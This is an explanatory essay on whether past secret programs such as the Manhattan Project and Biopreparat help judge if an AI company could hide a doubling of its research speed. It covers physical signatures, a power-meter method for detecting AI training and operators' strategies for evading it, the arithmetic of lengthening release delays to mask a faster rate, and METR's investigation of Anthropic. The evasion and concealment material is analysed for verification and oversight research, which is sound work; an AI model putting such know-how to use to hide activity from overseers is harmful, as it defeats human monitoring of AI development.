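# Where past secret programs fail as guides to concealed AI acceleration

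## What is compared, and how an argument from precedent works

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. AI acceleration is any resulting increase in the rate of AI progress. Much of this work happens on private computers, with systems that nobody outside the company can use. People who ask whether a company could double its rate of progress without outsiders knowing often reason from secret programs of the past, above all the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. They treat these programs as precedents, meaning evidence about what a secret AI effort would be like.

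A doubling is a realistic figure. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the speedup to AI. METR's researchers had seen internal data. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Outsiders had some warning, because Anthropic had published its own estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks earlier. But Anthropic invited METR in. It is harder to tell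 how much a company could hide if it tried, and the precedents are supposed to help answer that.

Six programs come up repeatedly:

- The Manhattan Project (United States, 1942–1945) built the first atomic bombs.
- Colossus (Britain, 1944–1945) was a set of electronic machines for breaking the cipher on the German high command's teleprinter messages.
- The Soviet bomb project (1943–1949) set out to give the Soviet Union an atomic weapon of its own.
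- The U-2 (United States, from 1954) was a high-altitude aircraft for photographing the Soviet Union.
- Biopreparat (Soviet Union, 1970s to early 1990s) developed biological weapons inside a nominally civilian organization.
- Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography (1970–1974), which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

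### How an AI company makes progress

An AI model is a large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly giving the model data or tasks, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or do a task. Both take compute, which is the computing capacity a company owns or rents. A company that wants its models to do research has to run many copies of them, so it divides its compute among training new models, testing ideas, and running the models that help with both.

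A company can improve its models by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has, which is called algorithmic efficiency. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes one measure of efficiency, the amount of compute a developer needs to bring a model's training error down to a fixed value. If a new method reaches that value with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put the usual gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Because such gains multiply, doubling the rate doubles the exponent, so a company would gain a factor of 10 in one year instead of 3.2, and 100 in two years instead of 10.

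This kind of progress doesn't require matching growth in hardware. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain what it saw at Anthropic, which suggests that the explanation lies in methods, data and other things a company keeps on its own servers.

Some models never reach customers, and few reach them immediately. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before the public can. METR identified three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training ended between July and October 2026. The hold-back time is the interval between a model's first use inside the company and its release.

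Suppose a capability index, a single score combined from many tests, has been rising by 12 points a year, and one company doubles its own rate to 24. If the company releases every model a fixed three months after first using it, outsiders still see the faster rise, but three months late. To keep its released models improving at the old rate, the company has to keep lengthening the delay. If its internal rate is k times the old one, the delay must grow by 1 − 1/k months every month, or half a month when the rate doubles. If the company starts with no delay, after one year its best internal model scores 24 points above the starting level and its best released model scores 12 above. The released model is then six months old, and the gap between the two equals a full year of progress at the old rate.

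Releases come in steps and test scores are noisy, so a modest speedup could go unnoticed for a while even without a deliberate delay. Even with the internal scores, METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.

### What a program can hide, and from whom

The people who run a program can hide that it exists, how it works, how far it has progressed, or how fast it is progressing. Writers on secrecy tend to treat these as the same thing. The table lists them separately for the best-known precedent and for a present-day AI company.

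| What a program can hide | The Manhattan Project in 1944 | An AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Secret from the public and nearly all of Congress | Public knowledge |
| Method | Secret | Largely secret, since the leading companies stopped publishing their advances |
| Level reached | Secret until a bomb exploded | Secret until a release, or until the company reports on an internal model |
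| Rate of progress | Secret, and out of reach for anyone who did not know of the project | Uncertain to anyone who sees only released models |

Most of the precedents involve hiding a program's existence or its methods. Biopreparat hid a weapons program behind a civilian one. GCHQ openly employed cryptographers but kept a technique secret. American physicists also began by withholding methods. *Secrets*, Bernstein's review of a history of nuclear secrecy, recounts that the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* and that the details of the discovery did not appear until after the war. The Soviet bomb comes closest to a hidden rate of progress, because American officials expected one eventually but misjudged when it would arrive.

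A company that conceals AI acceleration is mainly hiding a rate, since everyone knows that the company exists and uses AI in its research. The workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* took seriously a scenario in which enormous acceleration happens secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside. One photograph or one defector can establish that a secret factory exists, but to establish that a rate has changed, an observer needs the level on at least two known dates, measured on the same scale, and some idea of the earlier rate. A company can make that calculation unreliable by obscuring the levels or the dates. But a fast rate soon produces a high level, which is harder to hide if anyone is to use it. A case in which spies found a hidden program is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have noticed a known program doubling its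 speed.

Whom a program is hidden from matters as much as what is hidden. Rivals, the developer's own government and the public have different means of finding out, so secrecy can hold against one and fail against another. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, observes that its secrecy kept Congress and the American public out of the discussion "but not Joseph Stalin".

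The government's role has also changed. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. The executive branch is among the outsiders to a private AI laboratory, and a company might have reasons to hide work from it that no wartime laboratory had.

A company can disclose its rate while hiding its method, as Anthropic did in November 2026. It let METR publish the rate but removed most of the evidence about what was driving it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, so the company was hiding its method chiefly from rivals. He accepted that the cuts make it harder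 for others to check METR's work.

### The form of the argument

An argument from precedent has this form: the precedent had features F and outcome O, the new case shares F, so we should expect O. For example, the managers of the Manhattan Project had a closed organization, strict rules and a strong motive for silence, and they kept the bomb from the public for three years. Someone might argue that an AI company can have all three features, so it could keep a doubling of its research speed from the public.

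The inference is only as good as the link between F and O. If some other feature produced the outcome and the new case lacks it, the shared features give no reason to expect that outcome again. Wellerstein argues that Germany and Japan stayed ignorant of the bomb largely because they had almost no working intelligence service inside the United States, rather than because of the project's guards and code names, and that they missed several high-profile leaks. The Soviet Union faced the same precautions and still penetrated the project deeply, so it is hard to credit them with German ignorance. An AI company that copied Los Alamos in every detail would have no reason to expect to stay hidden from an opponent as capable as the Soviet Union.

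The program stayed hidden from Congress because President Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds and officials turned away the members who asked questions. A private company has neither those funds nor the authority to turn legislators away, but it may not need them, since it never has to ask a legislature for an appropriation.

As that last point shows, a disanalogy, a difference that weakens the conclusion drawn from a precedent, removes a reason for expecting O but gives no reason to expect the opposite. The new case may reach the same outcome by a route the old one did not have. The Manhattan Project needed about 125,000 people at its peak. A company whose AI systems do much of the research might need to trust far fewer, in which case the failure of the wartime comparison would be no reason to expect the secret to come out.

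The known examples also make secrets look harder to keep than they are, because we know only the secrets that came out. If eight of twenty secret programs came to light within five years, seven came to light later, and five are still unknown, a historian who counts the known cases would find that eight of fifteen, or 53%, came out within five years. The true share would be eight of twenty, or 40%.

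Lists of great secret programs also rarely include attempts at secrecy that collapsed in their first month. Adding ten such failures to the imaginary twenty programs would raise the share that came out within five years to eighteen of thirty, or 60%. Leaving them out biases the share in the opposite direction from leaving out programs that are still secret, and nobody knows the size of either error. Which programs become known also depends heavily on chance. GCHQ, for example, disclosed its cryptography work in 1997, long after academic researchers had found the same thing independently, and it could have kept quiet.

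We therefore cannot use six famous programs to estimate the probability that a secret AI effort would stay secret, but they can show us how secrets are exposed or kept. If we know how a particular trace exposed a program, or why a particular group stayed silent, we can ask whether an AI company would leave the same trace or could keep its staff silent for the same reason. The selection problem weakens this kind of inference less, though a method of secrecy that has never failed would be missing from the record.

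### The dispute over the Manhattan Project

The comparison is old among AI researchers. By 2023, histories of the bomb project had become required reading for some of them, according to the journalist Dylan Matthews in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023). Aschenbrenner gave the comparison its most influential form. The New Atlantis reports in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and that he then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence. He therefore had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast.

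In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the history of the atomic bomb as an example of official delay. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility early, but others dismissed it. Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research. American officials ignored a 1941 British report for months, and a full-scale effort began only in December of that year. He expected AI to follow the same course, with a government project under way by 2027 or 2028.

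He reads the precedent as a sign that companies are poorly placed to conceal their work, and argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that no private firm could protect its models from a determined foreign state without government help. Yet he also points out that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though their staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The two claims are consistent because the trading firms are keeping secrets from commercial competitors, not from a state intelligence service. He also did not want to copy the wartime project's secrecy from Congress and even the Vice President.

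US officials quickly took up the comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan-style program to Congress in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The approach also met opposition from inside the industry. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned it could backfire. Aschenbrenner had forecast that the laboratories would merge and that Congress would appropriate trillions. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that neither had happened by May 2026, though some of the deadlines had yet to pass.

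Aschenbrenner's argument has the form set out above, and its weak point is the link between F and O. His premises are that AI is extremely powerful, that it is growing fast and that armies will depend on it. All three were true of electricity, yet no government confined its electrical engineers to a secret site. Steel and computing also developed mostly in private companies. States guard the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber or submarine, and buy the rest on the open market. Nuclear weapons are the exception. If AI turns out to be a general input like electric power, the precedent gives little reason to expect a closed national project, and concealment remains a question about private companies that sell products while they do research.

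In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), historian of science Joseph Martin and philosopher of science Marta Halina argue against the comparison. They say the bomb builders started from about half a century of established physics, whereas nobody yet understands the principles of intelligence. The builders also had a sharply defined problem, and after the Trinity test everyone on the project knew they had solved it. Emigration from Europe and the war had brought the world's experts together in one project. The funding, $2 billion or about $30 billion at 2019 prices, was unprecedented, and fear of a Nazi bomb motivated the staff.

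The point about money is out of date, since OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025. The other points hold up better, and two of them bear directly on concealment. AI has no equivalent of the Trinity test, so outsiders have no single event to wait for, and even large progress at a company can be disputed. The experts also work for competing firms, so no single authority can tell all of them to keep quiet. Martin and Halina accept only one similarity. They expect the people who build AI to have little say in its use, just as the scientists who built the bomb had little say in how it was used.

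In a 2013 piece that was not about AI, Wellerstein calls secrecy the "overriding factor" of the Manhattan Project, the policy that shaped everything else about it. A public call for a new Manhattan Project is therefore close to a contradiction, since the project's security officers would have silenced anyone who called for the original. Most people who invoke the project for AI mean a large, fast, expensive government program. They leave out the secrecy, so their arguments, for or against, seldom address what a company could hide.

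## Physical traces of weapons programs and of AI research

Even if the staff of a secret weapons program say nothing, outsiders can detect it from its use of uranium, electricity, water and land. Analysts call such observable traces of a hidden activity signatures. Nuclear programs left strong signatures, which is a large part of why people expect big secret efforts to be discovered. For AI acceleration, the most important traces are those from which an outsider could estimate the rate of progress.

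### Fallout from the Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. President Truman made the explosion public twenty-five days later. In his edited collection of the declassified documents, Burr (2009) describes how American agencies found out.

An atomic explosion in the open air creates radioactive fragments of split atoms, known as fission products, which the wind carries across borders. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked the Secretary of Defense whether anyone was watching for a foreign test. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that no one was. The military then tried out airborne filters during American tests in the Pacific, and by the spring of 1949 weather planes were flying regular routes with filter papers on board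 to catch the fragments.

On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper that registered 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. In their first-hand account, Northrup and Rock recall that the program had recently lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts to 50. A second filter paper from the same flight registered 153. The flight produced the system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111.

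It took more than two weeks to rule out a natural cause this time. On 9 September the director of the CIA could tell Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. Meanwhile further flights collected over 500 radioactive samples. Chemists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, and at the Los Alamos laboratory separated the elements in them and used the fission products to date the debris. If two products form in a known ratio R₀ and decay at rates λ₁ and λ₂, their ratio after a time t is R₀ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t), so measuring the ratio gives the age of the debris. The age pointed to late August, and weather records showed that the air had come from the Soviet Union. The debris also showed that the bomb used plutonium inside a uranium shell. Navy scientists extracted plutonium from rainwater in Alaska, and its composition matched an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

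The method worked because fresh fission products in that mixture have no ordinary source, and because American planes could collect them over the open ocean without Soviet permission. It also needed sensors paid for in advance. The rainwater project cost only $150,000, according to Cabinet (2009), but the Air Force's $30 million request for its first year of detection research was cut to $6 million.

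Fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test revealed how far the program had advanced, but too late to help anyone estimate its speed. American analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date for that test.

### Power lines in the Urals

The CIA's work on Soviet uranium came closer to measuring a rate. A bomb can use uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, and the Soviet plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals separated it by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The pumps needed enormous amounts of electricity. Lowenhaupt explains in *The Decryption of a Picture* that such a plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes. Anyone who knew the power could therefore estimate the plant's output.

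Soviet authorities classified information about electricity in the Urals. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the power supply of metropolitan Boston, found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. A board on the wall showed the power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters.

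Reeves first identified a hydroelectric station by matching its connections to a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications described the lines running from it, which let him identify the stations at the other ends. He counted the symbols he took for generators and checked his counts against the number of generators a British delegation had seen at two of the plants. Balloon photographs showed where the lines cut through the forest. A commemorative book gave the length of one important line as 102 miles. When Reeves measured that distance on a map, it ended at the enrichment plant instead of in the city of Sverdlovsk.

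By April 1959 he could add up how much power the lines and generating stations could deliver. He estimated the enrichment plant's supply at 1,000 megawatts (MW), give or take 15%, or about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He had drawn on 103 Soviet publications, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. That July a U-2 photographed the site, and detailed study of the pictures showed his figure was only about 10% too high.

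A plant of that size was hard to hide in the regional grid. A later CIA study that used satellite photographs, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, estimated the area's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. If the capacity was similar in 1959, the plant used roughly a seventh of it.

The estimate of uranium production depended on a stable relation between power and output, which the United States knew from running plants of the same kind. If Soviet engineers had found a way to separate twice as much uranium with the same electricity, Reeves would have measured the power correctly and underestimated production by half.

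Purchases left traces as well. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union, as Lowenhaupt recounts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. Calcium is used to make uranium metal, so American intelligence learned from the order that the Soviet project had moved to industrial quantities.

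Soviet planners also knew that heat could expose them. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a November 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, warned that steam from cooling towers would reveal the first plutonium plant. So he asked for a site beside a lake, and got one. The plant became part of one of ten closed cities that did not appear on maps.

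### Accidents and silences

Some traces reached people who were not looking for them. Fallout from the Trinity test of July 1945 contaminated the water that a distant paper mill used to make cardboard. Kodak packed X-ray film in the cardboard, and the film came out fogged. A Kodak physicist traced the spots on the film to an atomic explosion. The bomb was public knowledge by then, so this revealed no secret, but Kodak had detected a nuclear test without help from an intelligence service.

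Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign physics journals and found that papers on nuclear fission, a busy field two years before, had stopped appearing. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His inference was good because physicists had published freely until then, and he could see no ordinary reason for so many of them to stop at once. The leading AI companies have also stopped publishing their main advances, but commercial rivalry is enough to explain that, so an outsider can infer very little from their silence about whether research has recently sped up.

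The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a large effort can leave only faint traces. Biopreparat's institutes and factories used fermenters, dryers and cold rooms, which vaccine makers also need, so photographs of the buildings could not show what the equipment was for. The organization employed tens of thousands of people, yet the Soviet government kept its purpose from the public for most of two decades. People who had worked inside it supplied much of the evidence that finally exposed it.

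The one conspicuous accident came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The plant belonged to the same weapons effort but not to Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, so the official story was hard to refute from a distance. Outside scientists could not investigate properly on site until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The fission products from the 1949 Soviet nuclear test, by contrast, had no such alternative explanation and could be collected without visiting Kazakhstan.

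An AI data center is as conspicuous as an enrichment plant, but its equipment serves several purposes, as Biopreparat's did, so the equipment alone does not reveal what work is done inside.

### What a data center reveals

Research on detecting AI work is mostly about how governments could verify compliance with agreements to limit AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for hidden data centers from the task of accounting for what known ones are doing. A company that conceals AI acceleration may have no hidden data center, because it can use ones it has publicly announced. Outsiders therefore mostly face the task of accounting for what known data centers are doing.

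The buildings are easy enough to find. Researchers usually count AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 MW, or one kilowatt per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, 100,000 chips would draw 100 to 120 MW, about an eighth of what the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used.

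All that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment can reveal the building, as Kurchatov feared would happen with his reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 chips fit in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks unusual from above. They cite a satellite-image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. The 10,000-chip limit rests on that one analysis, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

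Even a large, steady load does not show what the power is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. The United States also had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock as well. Scher and Thiergart add that, as of 2024, data centers used more than 80% of their power for work other than AI.

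Records of chip sales help with this ambiguity, as the calcium orders did in 1946. Only a few firms can make advanced AI chips or their memory. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. So an outsider can often tell who has the hardware and roughly how much. But the owner can use the same chips for research or to serve customers.

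*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. The paper cites a study of the methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight such chips draw about as much power as a few electric kettles.

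Scher also gives the counterargument that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on the scale of training. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore have to test their ideas on big clusters. This makes their work more visible if they have to build a new cluster, but a leading AI company already has one.

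### Detecting training from a power meter

Finer measurements of power can reveal something about how a cluster is being used. The most developed proposal is Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate for a moment and then exchange results before the next step. They use more power while calculating and less while communicating. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Chips used for inference, which means answering customers' requests, handle a constantly changing mix of jobs, so their power use has no regular cycle.

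The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following a wandering signal from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out above the typical level. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

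V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the logarithm of the signal's strength in that band relative to the median. The second sum subtracts a penalty λ for each band the path moves between frames. The frequency of a real training rhythm changes slowly, so its path stays on a strong signal and incurs few penalties, while random fluctuations produce no such path. The method reports training when V exceeds a threshold that inference alone would exceed only 1% of the time.

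In simulations, the monitor detected between 96% and 100% of training runs from a single five-minute recording, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who try to hide their training. Against the most effective strategy they tested, the monitor caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In a small real experiment, an operator using that strategy needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard.

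These are good results for a simple instrument, but the power readings came from a model of a data center because the researchers had no measurements from a large site. The training half of the model follows published data, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms.

Access is a bigger obstacle for an outside observer. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so a billing meter that records a total every few minutes would miss the rhythm. The inspector has to own the meter, install it at the site and protect it from tampering. The Air Force didn't need Soviet permission to sample the air over the Pacific in 1949, but putting a meter on a company's power supply requires the company's consent or a law that mandates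 it.

An AI company with a meter on its power supply could still conceal a speedup. The power test is meant to detect training at a site that is supposed to be serving customers only. A company that openly trains models would set it off every day, whether or not the research behind those models had become twice as productive. Kimpson and colleagues note that telling permitted training from forbidden training would also require measuring the total energy used, which puts only a loose bound on the amount of computation.

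The method also separates training from inference, which is the wrong distinction for this purpose. A company's models are running inference when they write code or plan experiments. Ten thousand copies of a model doing research would probably produce much the same meter readings as ten thousand copies helping customers.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that draw 120 MW. It uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research, which includes training new models. It then moves 20,000 chips, or 20% of the cluster, from customers to research, and doubles its algorithmic efficiency over the same period. Research now has 60,000 chips, each doing twice as much useful training as before. Together they are equivalent to 120,000 of the old research chips, up from 40,000.

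| Reading | Before | After | Who could see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the site | 100,000 | 100,000 | No change |
| Average power draw | 120 MW | 120 to 130 MW | The electricity supplier, if there is a change |
| Training rhythm in the power supply | Present | Present, perhaps stronger | Someone with a fast meter on the site |
| Chips serving customers | 60,000 | 40,000 | Customers, indirectly |
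| Research capacity, in old research chips | 40,000 | 120,000 | The company |

The site's power draw barely changes if the 20,000 chips run AI systems that do research after the move, because they are still doing inference, but it rises if they train models. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that training uses about 90% of a chip's peak power on average and inference about 50%, on top of a constant overhead. Under those assumptions, the site's average draw rises by about 8%, to 130 MW. But they chose the inference figure themselves, and a supplier that noticed such a rise could attribute it to hot weather or more customers.

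Customers might notice more. If the new methods help only with training, the company has a third less capacity to serve customers, who may see slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices. Growing demand would have the same effects. If the company also learns to serve each request with two-thirds of the former compute, 40,000 chips can do the work of 60,000 and the service stays the same.

A company's building, chip count and electricity bill don't reveal how long its algorithms took to improve. At the usual gain of about 3.2-fold a year, a company needs around seven months to double its algorithmic efficiency, or three and a half if it has doubled its rate of progress. These physical traces could be the same in both cases.

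Reeves could estimate uranium production from power use because the relation between them was stable. In AI, the amount of training a megawatt supports changes every year, and acceleration largely means that it changes faster. Scher and Thiergart put the yearly improvement at about 1.6-fold for the work a chip does per watt and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. A company that keeps buying new chips therefore gets nearly five times as much effective training from a megawatt as it did a year earlier. If its algorithms improved at twice the usual rate, or 9-fold in a year, the factor would be about 14. An observer could not distinguish these two cases from power use alone, even with perfect measurements.

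A chip count would probably have missed the doubling at Anthropic too, since METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. AI hardware is easier to detect than many past secret programs, and certainly easier than Biopreparat. But acceleration is harder to detect than the hardware, so outsiders need evidence about the models themselves to find it.

A company's hardware at least limits what it can be doing. The usefulness of that limit depends on how much compute constrains AI research, which, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established. If every important advance requires large experiments, an outsider who knows the size of the cluster can rule out the most extreme speedups. The outsider can rule out little if researchers can make many of those advances on a few chips.

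## Measuring the speed of AI research from outside and from inside

Most outsiders judge a company's speed by the models it releases. They score each model on a set of tests, plot the scores against release dates and fit a line through the points. The slope of that line is the public rate of progress, which can differ from the real rate if the company changes how long it waits before releasing a model.

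Let I(t) be the capability of the company's best internal model at time t, and let d(t) be the hold-back time of the newest public model. The public then sees

P(t) = I(t − d(t))

and the slope of the public curve is

P′(t) = I′(t − d(t)) × (1 − d′(t))

where d′ is the number of months by which the delay grows each month. A constant delay makes d′ zero, so the public slope is the true one, only late. In the earlier example, where the internal rate doubles and the delay grows by half a month each month, the public slope is 2 × 0.5 = 1 times the old rate.

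Outsiders can also overestimate the speed of research. Suppose a company cuts its release delay from six months to two over a period of four months. Then d′ is −1, and its public models improve at twice the internal rate during those months even though its research is no faster. An outsider can't tell from the scores alone whether the company's research has sped up or its release delay has shrunk.

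### From test scores to a rate

The best-known index of public models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to the results of many models on many tests, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which includes models it has not released.

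The scale becomes unreliable as models approach full marks. Under this formula, going from 98% to 99% on a test implies as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can greatly change the estimate for a strong model.

Outsiders also have few data points. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each model's index score has a typical error of 2 points. After four months, the 95% margin of error on the estimated rate of improvement is about 17 points a year. It falls to about 11 after six months and to between 4 and 5 after a year. If the rate rises from 12 points a year to 24, an observer needs about half a year of releases to notice the difference and longer to be sure.

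Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how hard it is to tell from one strong model whether progress has sped up. Anthropic had fitted a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year to its earlier leading models, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. But the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was weaker and scored within about a point of the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's gain, suggests that the model may have used more training compute than the trend would predict, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It adds that Anthropic may optimize more for its own tests than for Epoch AI's.

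Revenue, another public indicator, can mislead in a different way, because combined revenue growth can accelerate even when each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share would by itself make the total grow faster.

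Informed outsiders underestimated the speedup at Anthropic. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff saw test scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcount, spending on AI agents, and counts of the code Anthropic's staff had written. They also read internal analyses and surveys and held about 15 interviews.

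Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's records of how they performed. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

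METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, rather than from its release. This largely removes d(t) from the formula and measures I(t) directly. By those dates, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

The unreleased models affected the figure somewhat and its interpretation more. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 times in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Those models also made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump at Mythos. One of them had finished training in July and was still unreleased when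 METR published, at least three months later.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about the relative difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considered for the lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to public tests less than its rivals do.

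Any such ratio also depends on the period before the change. A current rate of 24 points a year is twice an earlier rate of 12 but only 1.5 times an earlier rate of 16. METR thought Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look too large.

METR therefore gave a broader judgment alongside the index. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. This range reflects their opinion and is not a statistical interval, and some of the team disagreed with the central estimate.

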